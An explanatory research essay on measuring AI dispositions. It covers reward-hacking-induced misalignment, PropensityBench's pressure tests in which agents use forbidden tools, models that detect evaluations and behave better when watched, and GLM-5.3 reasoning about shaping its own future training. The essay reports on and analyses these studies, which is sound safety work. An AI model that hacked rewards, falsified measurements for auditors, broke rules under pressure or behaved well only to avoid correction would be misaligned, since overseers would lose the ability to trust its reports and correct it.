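Emergent misalignment can also start with reward hacking, which matters more in practice because developers cause reward hacking by accident. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that models trained in ways that taught them to hack their rewards became misaligned more generally. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the study also found that the model was still misaligned in some contexts after further training on human feedback.

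OpenAI's results were milder. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Their definition of misalignment covers malicious intent and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not, for example, a wish for more power. A different definition could give a different curve for the same models.

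Misalignment does not always spread more when more of the training data shows reward hacking. Clarke and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 970 examples and varied the share that showed reward hacking. Those examples included a system prompt that asked for the hacking. Developers use such prompts, called inoculation prompts, so that a model associates the bad behavior with the request instead of adopting it generally. Before this training, 4.3% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under the same prompt. After training, the rate was 6.7% when all the examples showed reward hacking but 15.7% when only a fifth or a quarter did. Under an ordinary system prompt, the rate hardly changed.

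Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary examples teach the model what sets the harmful ones apart, so it associates the bad behavior with the prompt. If so, the effect of a harmful example depends on the rest of the dataset, and a curve measured on harmful data alone might not show the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the number of rewarded hacks might be a better axis than training steps. Hacking can go from rare to common within a short stretch of training, as the earlier illustration with growing odds showed. Any wider misbehavior that resulted from hacking would then appear suddenly when plotted against steps, even if each rewarded hack had only a small effect.

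### Pressure within one situation

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents behave worse as the pressure on them increases step by step. Each agent got a task and two tools for completing it. The instructions forbade one of the tools and described the harm it would cause, but the permitted tool always returned an error, so the agent could finish only by breaking the rule.

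If the agent didn't break the rule, a message increased the pressure, and this continued through 12 levels. The agent had up to 12 turns at each level, but the run ended as soon as it used the forbidden tool. Each run used one of six kinds of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to the agent itself, offers of power, or hints that nobody was watching. Combining the 979 scenarios with the six kinds of pressure gave 5,874 tasks, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and agents that copy themselves or gather resources.

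On average, the 12 models used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of tasks with no pressure and 46.9% by the end. When asked separately, they identified it as forbidden in more than 99% of cases.

This looks like a strong effect of pressure, but the score counts any use of the tool up to a given level, so it can only rise. An agent that ignored the pressure would still get 13 chances to break the rule, one before the first message and one at each level. If its chance of doing so at each level were p, it would break the rule at some point with probability 1 − (1 − p)^13. The last column of this table applies that formula to the score without pressure:

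| Model | No pressure | After all 12 levels | Most that repetition alone would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |

The last column is an upper limit because differences between scenarios would only lower the figure, as they do for repeated attempts. Gemini 2.0 Flash is far above its limit, so something during the run must have made it more willing to break the rule. GPT-4o's increase is no larger than repetition alone could produce. Sehwag and colleagues report that over 90% of GPT-4o's uses of the forbidden tool came immediately after a pressure message. This suggests the messages mattered, but an agent that tends to decide at the start of each level would show the same pattern.

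Even for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cause could be the growing record of failed attempts in the conversation rather than the pressure. Starting a new conversation at each level would separate the two effects and give a curve that could fall as well as rise.

The horizontal axis is also a problem, because the 12 levels are in order but level 8 isn't twice as much pressure as level 4. If a score followed a power law in the level number with an exponent of 0.5, renumbering each level x as x² would keep the same order but change the exponent to 0.25. Each message also changes several factors at once, including the seniority of its sender. Some of these factors have natural units, such as the time left before a deadline, which runs from more than six months to less than an hour. An experiment that varied only the deadline could use the time left as its horizontal axis.

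The result also depends heavily on wording. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name and left the warnings unchanged, the final score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reports that the goals in GPT-5's system prompt significantly influenced how deceptively it behaved. These studies show that the situation matters a great deal, but it is too early to speak of a law because pressure is not yet a defined variable.

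### No fixed target between generations

Developers most want to forecast the next model's dispositions, but the argument for treating a disposition as a distribution applies only to one fixed model. A new generation can differ in ways that no single variable measures. For example, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese developer Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 by applying its predecessor's fine-tuning recipe to a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces, a change that parameter count would not reflect.

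General capability doesn't seem to predict dispositions either. In PropensityBench, models' scores correlated at only about 0.10 with their ratings on a public leaderboard, though with only 12 models, the true correlation could be moderate in either direction. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, but still falsified measurements for auditors and broke explicit promises in some tests.

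METR's time horizons have followed a regular trend even though training recipes changed. Developers all try to make their models more capable, which pushes that trend in one direction. But they try to remove deception when they notice it, so its rate in the next model depends partly on what they noticed in the last one and how well they fixed it.

A model that recognizes tests creates a different problem, because the measured rate of misbehavior may change while the disposition doesn't. Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in ordinary use but only 1% of the time when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 20% of tests, the measured rate is 8.2%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognizes 80% of tests, the measured rate is 2.8%. A series of such models, each recognizing slightly more tests than the last, would produce a smooth decline in the measured rate with no change in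 how they treat users.

Recognizing a test could also raise the measured rate. OpenAI researchers describe how a model can correctly identify an alignment test, where it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following them. In some scenarios, they found it hard to tell whether the model believed it was being tested at all. They can't simply correct the measured rate without knowing what a model believes about the test and how that belief affects its behavior.

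Training may have a similar problem. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research report that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons about how its actions will affect later training. For example, it sometimes considers that a misaligned action now could be reinforced and become more likely in future. They did not try to elicit this reasoning, and it appeared in environments that mention neither training nor future models. Their best guess is that it developed during reinforcement learning from reasoning about how to earn reward.

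In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. But Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals, by behaving well in training so that training doesn't change them. Measured misbehavior could then fall smoothly over training steps while the disposition stayed the same.

This would undermine the training-dose axis in particular. Every law of effort assumes that the experimenter sets the amount of effort, but a model that chooses its actions with later updates in mind partly determines what training reinforces. Two runs with the same number of steps could then deliver different doses. Højmark and Newman want researchers to look for such reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model, which would also show when in a run it begins.
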